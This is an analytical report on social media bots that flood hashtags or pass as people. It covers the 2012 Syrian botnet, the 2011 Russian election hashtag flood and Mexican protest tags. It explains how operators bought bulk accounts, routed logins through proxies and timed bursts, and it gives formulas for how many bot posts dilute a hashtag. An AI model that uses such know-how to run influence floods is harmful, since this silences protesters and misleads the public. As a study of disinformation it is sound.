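# Social Bots That Flood Hashtags and Social Bots That Pass as People

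## What social bots are and the two ways they distort discussion

A social bot is a social media account that posts or interacts where people do and is run wholly or partly by software. Many are harmless. *Social Media Bots* (McBride, Gold and Stricklin, 2020), a study for the US military by the research organisation CNA, describes a Twitter (now X) account that posted the highest and lowest temperatures in the United States each day, and another that posted from US census data, one American at a time.

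Other social bots distort public discussion in two main ways, and one account can use both. Imitating bots pose as people so that readers believe them or come to think that many others share a view. Flooding bots put so much material under a hashtag or search term that readers can no longer find the discussion they came for, and it hardly matters whether anyone takes these bots for human.

### Bots, botnets and a disputed definition

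Researchers have not agreed on how much automation makes an account a bot. Many accounts are partly automated, and some authors use the term "cyborg" for an account run by both a person and a program. *Exploring social bots* (2024) counts an account as a bot if it is "automated enough" to post material or interact with other users, but does not specify how much automation is enough.

Researchers also disagree about whether a social bot has to pretend to be human, which matters more here. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues thought it did. In *The Rise of Social Bots* (2015), an early and influential account, they defined a social bot as an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people on social media, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) distinguishes "socialbot", written as one word, from "social bot",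 a looser term that social scientists use for many kinds of automation. Even definitions of the looser term often require the bot to mimic people. That condition would exclude accounts that stuff a hashtag with obvious junk, which are half the subject of this report. The broad sense of the term includes them.

In research on social bots, a botnet is a group of social bots that one operator runs. The word has an older meaning in computer security, where it refers to a set of computers infected with malicious software that lets someone control them remotely. *Dissecting a Social Botnet* (Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald, 2016), a study of a botnet that posted about the Syrian civil war in 2012, carefully distinguishes the two meanings. The operator of a social botnet needs a supply of accounts but doesn't have to break into anyone's computer.

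### Hashtags, trends and search results

A hashtag is a word or phrase with a # sign in front of it. Users add one to a post to mark its topic, which X says lets other people follow the conversation in search. Nobody owns a hashtag, and anyone can join the discussion by typing it, which makes hashtags convenient but also vulnerable.

A trending list shows topics that are popular at the moment. X's version, Trends, favours what is popular now over what has been popular for a while or every day, and by default X tailors it to each user. The number of posts is only one factor in which topics appear. Clicking on a trend opens its search results, so the list also sends new readers to a tag. According to X's *Trends Recommendations*, the company leaves out posts from accounts it doesn't find credible, such as bots, newly created accounts and accounts with few followers, before it counts anything.

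The order of search results determines which posts readers see. A newest-first view sorts posts by time, and the software does no other ranking. X calls its version "Latest", and X's *Search Recommendations* describes it as showing matching posts in reverse chronological order, with posts from spam, protected, deactivated and similar accounts filtered out.

A ranked view orders posts by the platform's estimate of their relevance or quality. X calls this one "Top". Its software gathers about 500 candidate posts, scores them and shows the best 50. X gives the formula as

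score = 1 × engagement + 0.5 × health + 0.031 × relevance

The engagement score reflects how people respond to a post. A like, reply, repost or quote has a weight of 1, a click on a photo 0.5 and a long pause over the post 0.1. The health score reflects spam reports, blocks, broken rules and similar signals. The relevance score reflects how well the post matches the search term, how old it is and some other signals. X doesn't say whether the three scores use the same scale. If they do, a point of engagement counts about 32 times as much as a point of relevance, and a post with some engagement but little connection to the topic could outrank a relevant post with no engagement. In the newest-first view, an irrelevant post only has to be recent and include the hashtag to appear near the top.

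### What each kind of bot needs

A bot that imitates people fails if no person or software takes it for human. Ferrara and colleagues thought the new danger from bots was false popularity more than false claims, which had existed long before. Bots can make information look widely endorsed, whether or not it is true. The earliest bots, according to the same researchers, mostly just posted automatically, and the volume of their posts gave them away. Later ones filled their profiles with material from the web, kept to a human daily rhythm, answered questions and looked for popular users to follow.

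Social bots can mislead software as well as people. Ferrara and colleagues report a case in which a bot campaign created the appearance of a sustained discussion about a small technology company called Cynk. Automatic trading programs picked up the talk and began to buy and sell the shares heavily, and the company's market value rose 200-fold, to about $5 billion, before trading stopped. The posts did not have to persuade any reader, because the trading software treated them as real interest. A trending list works in a similar way. Posts from 300 accounts that pass as ordinary users add to a topic's count, whereas the same posts should add nothing if X's filter recognises the accounts as bots.

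Flooding a hashtag is much easier than passing as a person. It can work even when readers see at a glance that a machine wrote the posts, because the genuine posts they wanted are still buried far down the page. The bot doesn't need followers, a believable life story or an argument, and its operator doesn't need to know much about the place or the dispute. McBride and colleagues, who were considering how American forces might use bots, listed the "reduced need for cultural expertise" among the attractions and gave flooding as an example.

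A flooding bot has to fill space in a hashtag, and its posts must still be there when readers look. X removes known spam accounts even from the newest-first view, so the bot has to get past the spam filter, at least for a while. This is easier than passing for a person, and it is a different requirement because an operator can also meet it by replacing accounts as fast as the platform suspends them.

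### Three tactics on one hashtag

An example helps to distinguish three terms that recur in this literature. Suppose the residents of Corvell, an imaginary city, are marching against the closure of their hospital and sharing news of the march under #CorvellMarch.

Astroturfing means faking grassroots support by having many controlled accounts voice one view. For example, an operator might run 400 accounts posing as nurses, drivers and pensioners, each with its own name and photograph, and have them post remarks such as "I've been a nurse in Corvell for twenty years and the closure is overdue #CorvellMarch". The posts are on topic, and the deception works only if readers believe that each account belongs to a different person.

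Misdirection means using the topic's hashtag to point readers to unrelated events elsewhere. The operator's accounts post dramatic pictures of a ferry fire on another continent, each tagged #CorvellMarch. A reader looking for news of the march may end up following the fire instead.

In smoke screening, the operator hides an event behind a mass of unrelated posts about the same place or under the same hashtag. To hide the march in Corvell, the accounts post hundreds of times an hour about the new local tram timetable, a prize for a local school and the football club's latest signing, all of which could well be true.

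Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald drew these distinctions from the Syrian case. In their account, astroturfing promotes one side's point of view, whereas misdirection and smoke screening bring in material that may be unrelated to the dispute. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, describe the difference between misdirection and smoke screening as one of degree, with misdirection a step further from the topic. In the original version, the two also work differently. Misdirection depends on something worth looking at, so a single striking picture might be enough, while a smoke screen depends on quantity. But if an operator posts enough about ferry fires, those posts bury the march just as the tram timetables do, and at that volume both tactics are forms of flooding.

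### Where flooding falls in two earlier classifications

Stieglitz and colleagues reviewed 103 papers on social media bots and classified the bots by intent (malicious, neutral or benign) and by imitation of human behaviour (high or "low to none"). Astroturfing bots are malicious and high in imitation, while news bots and earthquake-warning bots are benign and low in imitation. Spam bots, which often publish large numbers of nearly identical messages in a short time, are malicious and low in imitation. The simplest flooding bots belong in the same category.

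However, the grid has no separate cell for flooding, and it misplaces the most relevant example. Stieglitz and colleagues list "social botnets in political conflicts" under high imitation and cite the Syrian study, but that study concluded that its botnet "did not work to mimic human behavior whatsoever". Despite their own definition, Ferrara and colleagues had already remarked in 2015 that the Syrian case suggested some advanced bots might aim to misdirect attention instead of mimicking people. The most likely reason for the misplacement is that the grid reserves the word "social" for bots that imitate people, so a botnet that its discoverers called social was placed in the top row.

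The imitation scale also mixes writing like a person with claiming to be one, and only the second is deception. Joke-writing bots are in the high row because their posts read like a person's, although many of them say in their profiles that they are bots.

McBride and colleagues sort by activity and leave imitation out. The table gives their six activities, with invented examples from Corvell.

| Activity | What the bots do | On #CorvellMarch |
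|---|---|---|
| Distributing | Post their own content | A bot posts the route of the march every hour |
| Amplifying | Extend the reach of someone else's content | Bots repost the mayor's statement thousands of times |
| Distorting | Change the balance of a conversation, usually by adding doubt and discord | Bots spread conflicting rumours about who is paying the marchers |
| Hijacking | Take over a conversation and change its message | Bots turn the tag into a celebration of the closure |
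| Flooding | Overwhelm a conversation or an account | Bots fill the tag with holiday photographs |
| Fracturing | Split a conversation with a misspelled tag | Bots push #CorvelMarch until the platform suggests it to users |

McBride and colleagues give flooding its own category, separate from hijacking. A hijacker wants the audience to stay and hear a different message, while someone who floods a tag wants the conversation to end because nobody can find it. Their category also includes burying a single user under notifications. Misdirection and smoke screening both fit under flooding when done in bulk, while astroturfing would fall somewhere between amplifying and distorting.

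This scheme is hard to apply because it classifies bots by their primary purpose. If the holiday photographs on #CorvellMarch come from somebody who wants to silence the marchers, the activity counts as flooding. If they come from a travel agency's spam bots, which attach whatever tag is popular that day, it counts as distributing, though the marchers' posts are equally hard to find. McBride and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and note that spam bots can also flood a hashtag. Classifying the bots still requires knowing the operator's purpose, which may not be clear from the posts alone. The intent side of the 2017 grid has the same problem, but an observer can identify flooding as an effect without knowing the motive.

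### Human likeness and relevance are separate

A bot can look human and still post rubbish, so crude spam and human-looking argument are not the only two combinations. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, comes close to that two-way split when it describes spambots as accounts that spread unwanted messages and hijack popular topics, and social bots as accounts that mimic human activity to spread content inconspicuously. The first description concerns what a bot posts and where, and the second concerns its disguise, so a bot can easily fit both.

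The Corvell accounts show that a bot can look human without staying on topic, and vice versa. The false nurse does both. An account with a family photograph and a chatty manner that keeps posting about its garden under #CorvellMarch looks just as human but is off topic. A nameless account that repeats "Close the hospital" every thirty seconds is on topic but obviously automated. One that posts random punctuation with the tag neither looks human nor stays on topic. Any of the four can contribute to a flood if there are enough posts, because on-topic posts take up as much room as off-topic ones.

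A bot that passes as a person used to take more work to build than one that floods a hashtag, at least if its posts had to vary and read naturally. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports that generative AI now lets bots produce text so human-like that traditional content-based detection no longer works. Imitating bots gain the most from this. But an operator who only wants volume can also give every post in a flood different, plausible wording with little extra effort, so crude text is a less reliable sign of a flooding bot than it was in 2012.

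A flood also does not require software. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0049*, an entry in a catalogue of methods used in influence campaigns, lists "patriotic trolls" alongside bots as an effective means of flooding. In June 2020, fans of Korean pop music buried #whitelivesmatter under videos of their favourite singers, with no sign of automation. Large numbers of people who agree on a hashtag can do by hand most of what a botnet does, but only while they are willing and have the energy to keep posting.

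## The Syrian botnet of 2012

The Syrian botnet that gave rise to the terms misdirection and smoke screening was active on Twitter from April to November 2012. People had started complaining about junk under #Syria a year earlier.

### Spam on #Syria in 2011

*Spam Bots Flooding Twitter to Drown Info About #Syria Protests* (Global Voices, April 2011), by the Syrian blogger Anas Qtiesh, described two groups of accounts that were disrupting the #Syria hashtag a few weeks into the protests against Bashar al-Assad's government. The first group consisted of new accounts, mostly without profile pictures, that insulted and threatened anyone who sympathised with the protesters. Users believed that intelligence agents ran these by hand. The second group, which Qtiesh thought more damaging, consisted of automated accounts that looped through fixed lists of tweets.

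Qtiesh identified seven of the automated accounts. Two posted photographs of Syria from the same list, two posted old results from the Syrian football league, and one posted links to Syrian comedy shows. Each of these five tweeted every two minutes. A sixth posted pro-government news every three minutes, and the seventh threatened supporters of the protests every five minutes, day and night. At those rates, the seven accounts would have produced about 180 tweets an hour. Most of them only took up space, but the seventh crudely imitated a person, so the group used both methods.

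A follow-up on Global Voices explained that this mattered, even though nobody had deleted any protest tweets, because journalists and other observers had come to rely on Twitter's search to find news of the protests. By 19 April, Twitter had stopped showing the seven accounts' tweets under #Syria, though their followers could still see them. The International Press Institute, a press-freedom group, reported in *Syrian Government Intensifies Crackdown on Social Media* that Twitter had refused to ban the accounts outright.

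Qtiesh blamed the Syrian government, on the evidence that Eghna, a technology company in Bahrain, listed one of the photograph accounts among its success stories. Eghna replied that the Syrian government had never been its customer, that real people ran both photograph accounts, and that pictures of Syria were a proper use of #Syria. Global Voices answered that it made no claim about the client's ties to any government, and that the accounts had spoiled the hashtag for other users whatever their owners intended.

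### How retweets exposed 130 accounts

Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald found the botnet while studying something else. In April 2012 they began collecting tweets that contained the name of Syria or of one of five Syrian cities, in English or Arabic. Over 18 months they collected 150,000 to 500,000 tweets a day, about half in each language. They mapped who retweeted whom around events such as the Houla massacre of May 2012. (A retweet, which X now calls a repost, passes on another user's tweet.) The same clusters of users retweeting each other appeared repeatedly in these maps.

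From these clusters, Abokhodair and colleagues picked 20 very active users and looked up their profiles. Twitter had suspended 17 of them, and all 17 had stopped tweeting at the same time, around 06:30 UTC on 20 November 2012. Their last tweets were all retweets of one automated news account, which the researchers gave the pseudonym @GB1. The researchers then traced the retweets back in time from these accounts and found 130 usernames.

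"Dissecting a Social Botnet" describes the botnet as active for 35 weeks but places its suspension in week 33. The two extra weeks may come from accounts that Twitter did not suspend, or they may be the end of the observation period.

### Core, generator and peripheral bots

The 130 accounts did not all behave alike. Abokhodair and colleagues classed 115 of them as core bots, including @GB1, which they called the generator bot because it supplied material for the rest. They called the other 15 peripheral bots. A week has 10,080 minutes, which gives these posting rates:

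| Accounts | Tweets per week | One tweet every |
|---|---|---|
| Core bots, whole period | 1,641 | 6.1 minutes |
| Botnet accounts after week 14 | 3,449 | 2.9 minutes |
| Core bots, week 28 | 5,733 | 1.8 minutes |
| Generator bot | 2,384.5 | 4.2 minutes |
| Peripheral bots | 11 | 15 hours |

The second and third figures are medians. The others are labeled only "M", which normally stands for a mean, but the researchers also use "M" for lifespans that they later call medians. Either way, no person tweets every six minutes for weeks without sleeping.

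Nearly half of a typical core bot's tweets were retweets of other bots in the network, and these made up 99% of its retweets. The operator seems to have spent the first few months experimenting. Forty-three core bots lasted less than six weeks, all of them in the first 11 weeks, while 23 others lasted more than 25 weeks. The pattern settled in week 14, when @GB1 appeared. It wrote thousands of tweets and retweeted almost nothing, while the other core bots retweeted it heavily. Each of its tweets ended in a hashtag of three random letters, such as #wqz, which the researchers took to be some kind of identification code.

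Abokhodair and colleagues suspected that the peripheral bots were ordinary users who had retweeted one or more of the botnet's tweets without knowing where they came from. This is probably right, because when every core bot fell silent in week 20, the peripheral accounts carried on tweeting. The evidence for common control is therefore stronger for the 115 core bots than for all 130 accounts. The core bots were never all active at once, and the number active rose from two in week 1 to 64 in week 28.

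### What the botnet posted

To compare the botnet with other users, the researchers drew three random samples of about 1,000 tweets each: one from the botnet, which tweeted in Arabic, one from other Arabic tweets and one from English tweets. They left out retweets and sorted each tweet by topic, following links where these still worked. The main results were:

| Category | Botnet | Arabic | English |
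|---|---|---|---|
| News about the war | 52.6% | 35.0% | 37.6% |
| Other (Syria or other countries, but not clearly the war) | 31.8% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Opinion | 12.4% | 45.3% | 25.8% |
| Spam or phishing | 1.3% | 1.0% | 24.9% |
| Testimonial (personal experience of the war) | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Breaking news | 0.4% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Conversation | 0.1% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Pop culture | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
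| Tweets coded | 1,022 | 1,026 | 1,000 |

Many of the botnet's news tweets linked to one of three websites associated with SANA, the Syrian state news agency, and they often called the opposition terrorists. The other users linked to a wider range of outlets, such as Al Jazeera and the BBC. Ordinary Arabic users mostly expressed opinions, and many expressed shock at the war or prayed for its victims. No tweet in the botnet's sample described living through the war.

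The researchers expected the botnet to attract readers with celebrities, music and sport, and created the pop culture category partly for that reason. Only seven of the botnet's 1,022 tweets belonged there. The accounts that Qtiesh found had posted football results and comedy clips in 2011, which would have filled that category, so the 2012 botnet was doing something rather different.

### How "Other" became two tactics

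The botnet used the "Other" category about eleven times as much as ordinary Arabic users did. Abokhodair and colleagues classified the botnet's 325 "Other" tweets by setting, labelling 59% international and 41% local. These make up about 19% and 13% of all the botnet's coded tweets.

The local tweets reported Syrian news unrelated to the war. One announced 13,500 jobs in a youth employment programme, and another said that a state film body would produce 25 short films. The researchers called this smoke screening. The international tweets carried #Syria but were about events elsewhere, such as Hurricane Sandy's approach to New York, restrictions on demonstrations in Bahrain and the sexual abuse scandal at the BBC. The researchers called this misdirection, a term from stage magic.

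Both labels assume a purpose, but most of the same tweets could also have come from a careless news feed. @GB1 was a news aggregator, an account that collects stories from elsewhere, and the botnet relied heavily on a few pro-government websites. Such sites publish foreign news and ministry announcements alongside war reports. A program that copied their headlines and added #Syria to each one would produce close to the observed mix of topics, even if its operator only wanted to promote the sites. The BBC story, for instance, came from Syria Steps, one of the three sites the botnet linked to most. This doesn't rule out a deliberate distraction, since somebody still chose to put #Syria on a story about a hurricane, but the topics alone aren't enough to show whether the mix was planned.

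Some of the "international" tweets may also have been arguments about the war. A story about repression in Bahrain can make readers wonder why critics of Assad say less about Bahrain's rulers. One of the botnet's opinion tweets made that comparison, mocking Arab activists who saw liberation in Syria and terrorism in Bahrain. A story that discredits the BBC could also help a government that disliked its coverage.

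### Was it mostly a flood?

Abokhodair and colleagues concluded that the botnet seemed "mostly interested in flooding" war-related hashtags with unrelated material, but their own table doesn't support "mostly". More than half of the coded tweets were war news, and including opinion brings the share to 65%. Most of the botnet's original tweets were about the war and gave the government's side of it.

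The comparison with English users weakens the conclusion further. If "Other", spam and pop culture all count as off topic, the botnet's share was about 34% and the English sample's was 29%. The English junk came largely from accounts that used the war to sell things or to trick people into giving up personal details. Somebody searching in English would have met nearly as much irrelevant material without the botnet. But the botnet tweeted in Arabic, and it stood out there because the off-topic share among other Arabic users was only 4%.

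The volume of the botnet's tweets is better evidence of flooding than their topics. The study does not give the botnet's share of all the tweets collected, but its figures allow a rough estimate. In week 28, 64 core bots were active and posted a median of 5,733 tweets each, or about 52,000 a day in total. The collection took in 150,000 to 500,000 tweets a day, so the bots' share was between a tenth and a third. This estimate is loose because multiplying a median by the number of accounts does not give a true total, and the daily range covers the whole 18 months. It also applies only to the peak. If a third of the bots' tweets were in "Other", as in the coded sample, that category made up roughly 17,000 tweets a day, or 3% to 11% of the collection.

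The botnet probably crowded the hashtag in October 2012, mainly with propaganda about the war and partly with other news. Nobody measured whether this made it harder for readers to find genuine reports.

### What the botnet's retweets achieved

The study measured the botnet's influence by counting how many of the 100 most retweeted tweets each week came from it. Over 35 weeks, the botnet accounted for 181 of 3,500 tweets, about 5%. None appeared in the first third of the botnet's life, and most appeared near the end.

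This measure suits a campaign of false popularity much better than flooding, which doesn't need any one tweet to be popular. The most successful tweets look like part of such a campaign. In week 29 a tweet asking who had assassinated "General Hassan" ranked fourth with 1,041 retweets, and in week 28 another tweet ranked twelfth with 730. All of these retweets came from the botnet. In the study's English translation, the week 28 tweet quotes a Lebanese journalist as saying that Hezbollah had nothing to do with "the killing in #Syria", but in the Arabic the journalist says that neither Hezbollah nor Syria had anything to do with the killing.

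A car bomb in Beirut killed Wissam al-Hassan, a Lebanese intelligence chief, on 19 October 2012, and many immediately suspected Syria and its allies. Counting back from the suspension puts that date in week 28, the botnet's busiest. So at its height the botnet was defending the Syrian government on one of the month's biggest stories, which is closer to astroturfing than to a smoke screen.

Only 15 of the 181 tweets were retweeted by accounts that the researchers judged likely to be human. All 15 were news or opinion. None were about hurricanes or short films, although such tweets can distract readers who don't retweet them. The Bahrain joke had the most human retweets, with 237. The study lists "1043 bot accounts" alongside these, but the botnet had only 130 accounts, so the figure must include repeated retweets or repeated copies of the same text.

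Twitter suspended the botnet five weeks after its peak. The researchers did not know when the company had first noticed it, and suggested that tweeting in Arabic might have helped it last so long.

### Did it imitate people?

The claim that the botnet made no attempt to mimic people rests on its posting rates and mix of topics. The rates are good evidence, but the topics are weaker evidence because the study compares a group's average with the average of many different users, and plenty of real people post nothing but news. The comparison samples were not purely human either, since the English one contained a lot of spam.

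The retweeting also complicates the claim. Abokhodair and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary student, Laila, who finds a pro-government headline with thousands of retweets and wonders, "Who are these people?" Laila is suspicious, but a less careful reader might take the number as a sign of wide support. The bots behind it would have passed as a crowd with very little work, even if every one of their profiles looked fake on close inspection.

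*The Art of Social Bots* (Latah, 2019) cites the 237 human retweets as an example of a bot mimicking human interests, but also lists the botnet as a case of misdirection and smoke screening. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* records that the Syrian study defines social bots as accounts that seem to act much as a person might, which is hard to reconcile with the study's main finding.

### How reliable the coding is

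Much of the argument depends on whether the "Other" tweets had nothing to do with the war. A single native Arabic speaker made that judgment, coding both the botnet's tweets and the ordinary Arabic ones. The team could not find a second fluent Arabic speaker for the reliability test, so two coders compared their coding of 120 English tweets instead.

They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

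κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The coders scored 0.64 overall. The category shares in the English sample imply a chance agreement of about 27%, so the coders probably agreed on roughly three tweets in four. They scored 0.74 for news but only 0.49 for "Other". That category made up 3.9% of the English sample, so a test on 120 tweets would have included about five "Other" tweets. The study reports no agreement test for the division into local and international tweets, which is the basis for distinguishing smoke screening from misdirection.

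The gap between 31.8% and 2.8% is too wide for ordinary coding errors to explain, especially as the same person coded both samples. The finer division into 19% and 13% is much less certain. Leaving out retweets also matters, because they made up about half of the core bots' activity. The botnet's tweets in the weekly top 100 had a similar mix of topics, which suggests that the bots retweeted indiscriminately, but nobody coded the retweets as a whole.

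### Who ran it

Abokhodair and colleagues did not identify the operator. The links to state media and the language about terrorists suggest someone on the government's side, perhaps an agency, a contractor or a group of enthusiasts. The researchers were mostly careful about the botnet's purpose, writing that flooding "may have been" one of its goals.

Later descriptions of the botnet were less careful. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Project Presentation at AoIR 2015* (2015) summarises a paper by Abokhodair's team and states as fact that programmers employed by Syrian intelligence spread the bots. For this it cites a Guardian article from April 2011, a year before the botnet's first recorded activity. It also states that the botnet posted more than 3,000 tweets a day in English and Arabic, although the original study describes the tweets as Arabic. The 3,000 figure seems to have been confused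 with the number of tweets that the researchers coded by hand, two-thirds of which came from users outside the botnet.

The story about Bahrain was also still being repeated in 2017. In the interview *Philip Howard on Computational Propaganda's Challenge to Democracy* (Jackson, 2017), Howard, who led Oxford's research on computational propaganda, said that Assad's government "is believed" to have hired a Bahrain firm to fill the hashtag with soap operas, football scores and beach pictures. Howard did not mention Eghna's denial. Neither Qtiesh's report nor the 2012 study contains evidence of such a contract.

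## How flooding a hashtag works

The Syrian studies cover what the bots posted, but not what people found when they searched. There is better evidence about a flood of Russian hashtags in December 2011, because researchers could examine Twitter's records of registrations, logins and searches. In *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* (2012), Thomas, Grier and Paxson found that 25,860 fraudulent accounts sent 440,793 tweets to 20 hashtags on 5 and 6 December. At the time, Russians were arguing over the results of a parliamentary election and protesting in Moscow's Triumfalnaya Square.

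The attack began with a short burst on the first day. On the second day, the bots posted a steady flow of incomprehensible tweets mixed with partisan jeers. At the attack's peak, they sent 1,846 tweets a minute. Thomas and colleagues call this kind of flooding "message dilution".

To find the bots, the researchers took everyone who had used #триумфальная ("Triumphal", after the square) and looked at the other hashtags those users had posted. They kept the 20 tags with at least 1,500 participants, which gave them 46,846 accounts. Twitter's spam filter had already suspended 24,203 of these. The researchers also counted as bots 1,657 accounts whose registration details resembled those of the suspended ones, and a manual check of 150 of them found that 2% were mistakes. They treated the other 20,986 accounts, which took both sides in the dispute, as legitimate users.

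### Where the accounts came from

A flood this large needs many accounts. Almost all the Russian bots (99.5%) had each registered with a separate address at mail.ru, a Russian email service, and their names and email addresses followed four patterns. Thomas and colleagues kept the patterns secret so that spammers wouldn't change them.

When the researchers applied the same patterns to every mail.ru registration from the previous year, they found 975,283 suspicious accounts. Twitter had suspended only a fifth of them. About 80% had no friends, followers or tweets, although they had existed for months. A manual check of 150 accounts suggested that about 4% of the matches were wrong, so the total is a rough estimate.

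The attackers used less than 3% of this pool. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the attackers had probably bought their accounts from a business that registered them in bulk and sold them to spammers. The links between accounts support this. Most accounts in the pool followed nobody, but a typical attack account followed 121 others, about three-quarters of them bots, so somebody had evidently connected the accounts after buying them. Some of these links dated from May 2011, which suggests that one buyer had controlled the accounts for months.

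That buyer had used them for politics before. In May, 4,215 of the accounts tweeted for the first time, mocking a prominent anti-corruption blogger. By December the network had sent nearly 1.8 million tweets, many of them one-sided political opinions mixed with unrelated news headlines, much like the Syrian botnet's tweets a year later. Hardly anyone can have seen the early tweets, because the accounts had no genuine followers and used no hashtags. Adding a busy hashtag to similar material put it where people could see it.

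The attackers also needed many internet connections, because Twitter restricted how much a single address could do. On 6 December they logged in from 11,356 different addresses. Over the surrounding three months, only 1% of the bots' logins came from Russia, compared with 56% of legitimate users' logins. The largest share of the bots' logins, 14%, came from Japan. Thomas and colleagues inferred that the attackers were working through hijacked computers (a network of which is also called a botnet) or proxy services, which relay traffic from elsewhere.

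A blacklist of addresses known for email spam and malicious software contained 39% of the bots' addresses, but also 21% of the legitimate users'. The difference suggests that some of the bots' machines had a history of other abuse, but it doesn't show that 39% of them were infected.

Verkamp and Gupta (2013), in *Five Incidents, One Theme*, built on the Russian study by comparing five floods from 2011 and 2012. Two were related to China, and the others to Syria, Russia and Mexico. The spam varied so much between incidents that Verkamp and Gupta found it hard to generalise, and they thought spammers were learning to mimic human activity closely. The feature common to all five was that the accounts had automatically generated usernames and were registered in blocks.

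An operator still has to get thousands of accounts for each flood but can easily change the wording, so a filter trained on the text of one flood might be little use against the next. Operators probably began making bots act more like people to fool spam filters rather than readers.

### Choosing a hashtag

The Russian attackers used hashtags that people had already adopted, including the words for "election" and "rally", the date of the protest and the name of the opposition blogger Alexey Navalny. Anyone looking for news might have searched several of these.

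Users can respond to a flooded hashtag by moving to another. In Mexico in 2014, people protesting over the disappearance of 43 student teachers gathered under #YaMeCanse ("I am tired"), a remark by the official in charge of the investigation. When spam filled the tag, they switched to #YaMeCanse2 and then #YaMeCanse3. *On the influence of social bots in online protests* (Suárez-Serrato, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) reports that the alleged spam accounts followed. The numbering continued to at least #YaMeCanse25.

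Moving to a new hashtag is harder for people than for bots. Protesters have to tell each other about the new tag, but the bots' operator can also see any public announcement and only has to change one word in a program to follow them. People who come back a day later may not know which numbered hashtag the discussion has moved to.

### The arithmetic of a newest-first view

Suppose that genuine posts arrive under a hashtag at a rate of g a minute and bot posts at a rate of s. In a newest-first view with no filtering, the genuine share of the results is

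g / (g + s)

A post drops out of the first N results once N newer ones have arrived, so the number of minutes it stays there is

N / (g + s)

If the bots spread their tweets evenly and put one of the tags in each, the Russian peak of 1,846 tweets a minute over 20 hashtags works out at about 92 a minute per tag. This example also assumes that people were posting 10 genuine tweets a minute under each tag, and that a reader looks at the first 15 results, the average number a Twitter search returned at the time.

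Without the bots, each tweet would stay in the first 15 for 90 seconds. With them, the genuine share falls to 10/102, or about 10%, and each tweet stays in the first 15 for about nine seconds. The reader sees one or two genuine tweets among the 15 and has to scroll through roughly 100 to find 10.

Twitter's ranked search returned 53% fewer bot tweets than its newest-first search. If ranking removes 53% of the 92 bot tweets and keeps all 10 genuine ones, 43 bot tweets remain, and the genuine share rises to 10/53, or about 19%. The table adds two other cases, also with 10 genuine tweets a minute.

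| Case | Bot tweets a minute | Genuine share | Time in first 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 0 | 100% | 90 seconds |
| Bots' average over the two days, spread evenly | 7.7 | 57% | 51 seconds |
| Peak, spread evenly | 92 | 10% | 9 seconds |
| Same peak with 53% of bot tweets removed | 43 | 19% | 17 seconds |
| Reported peak on #Triumfalnaya | 600 | 1.6% | 1.5 seconds |

The time in the fourth row is only a rough guide, because a ranked view doesn't sort strictly by time.

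Ten genuine tweets a minute is a reasonable guess for one tag. The legitimate users sent 876,774 tweets over the two days, or about 15 a minute for each of the 20 tags, but some of those tweets probably used none of the tags.

The even spread is a much worse assumption. ABC News reported at the time that Maxim Goncharov, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, had seen anti-protest messages arrive under #Triumfalnaya at 10 a second, or 600 a minute, which is more than six times the even share. A tweet can also carry several hashtags and appear under each of them. The participant counts for the 10 busiest hashtags add up to 130,290, but only 46,846 accounts took part, so the average account used nearly three of those hashtags at some point.

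Turning the first formula round gives the number of bot posts needed to reduce the genuine share to p:

s = g(1 − p) / p

To halve the genuine share of a hashtag's posts, an operator has to add one bot post for every genuine one. Reducing that share to 10% takes nine bot posts for every genuine one, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. Small discussions are therefore much easier to flood than large ones. #YaMeCanse had about 500,000 tweets on its busiest day, or roughly 350 a minute. If they were all genuine, which they probably weren't, another 92 bot tweets a minute would have made up only about a fifth of the total. But at 350 tweets a minute, each one stays among the newest 15 for less than three seconds, so a newest-first view of a very busy tag is hard to follow even without bots.

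### Why timing matters

Over the full two days, the Russian bots sent only a third of the tweets in the study. They could dominate the hashtags because they tweeted in bursts. At their peak rate, they would have sent all 440,793 tweets in four hours.

A newest-first view also recovers quickly. Once the bots stop, 10 genuine tweets a minute will push the spam out of the first 15 places in a minute and a half, though anyone who scrolls back will still see it. The operator therefore has to keep the bots posting or time the flood for when people urgently need the tag.

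A Mexican protest in December 2014 shows why a short flood can matter. An anonymous user posted a map under #RompeElMiedo ("Break the Fear") to warn protesters about an area full of police. According to Vice's *How Mexican Twitter Bots Shut Down Dissent*, bots began filling the hashtag with spam 20 to 30 minutes later, and arrests started soon afterwards. This account comes from Erin Gallagher, a writer who was following the protest online from Pennsylvania. Gallagher told the press-freedom group CPJ, in *Disrupting the Debate*, that the spam had arrived "all of a sudden". The nonsense, random words and symbols made the tag unusable. Gallagher acknowledged that the police might have beaten the same protesters if the tag had stayed clear.

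Flooding mostly affects people who rely on search. X tells users that their posts may be hard to find in the results for a busy trend but that their followers will always see them. A protester who already follows the organisers can still get their warnings, but someone who has just arrived, or a journalist abroad who doesn't know whom to follow, is much more likely to miss them.

### What Twitter's search returned

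Thomas and colleagues also examined search results for the 20 hashtags during the attack. Twitter offered a newest-first view ("real-time" in the study) and a ranked view ("relevance"). The ranked view favoured popular tweets and accounts close to the searcher's contacts and interests, and gave some weight to how recent a tweet was.

| | Newest-first view | Ranked view |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 233,000 | 1.1 million |
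| Tweets returned | 2,923,022 | 17,276,281 |
| Bot tweets compared with newest-first view | – | 53% fewer |
| Bot tweets among the five most recent results | – | 64% fewer |

The ranked view was the default, and more than four in five searches used it. Most people who searched for these hashtags therefore saw some of the flood, but not the worst of it.

The benefit of ranking depends on whether genuine tweets replace the bot tweets it leaves out. The 19% genuine share in the earlier example assumes that nothing replaces them and the list gets shorter. If the search still returns 15 results and genuine tweets fill the gaps, the number of bot tweets falls from 13 or 14 to about six, and the genuine share rises to 58%. This is probably closer to what happened, because ranked searches returned about 16 tweets on average, compared with about 13 for newest-first searches.

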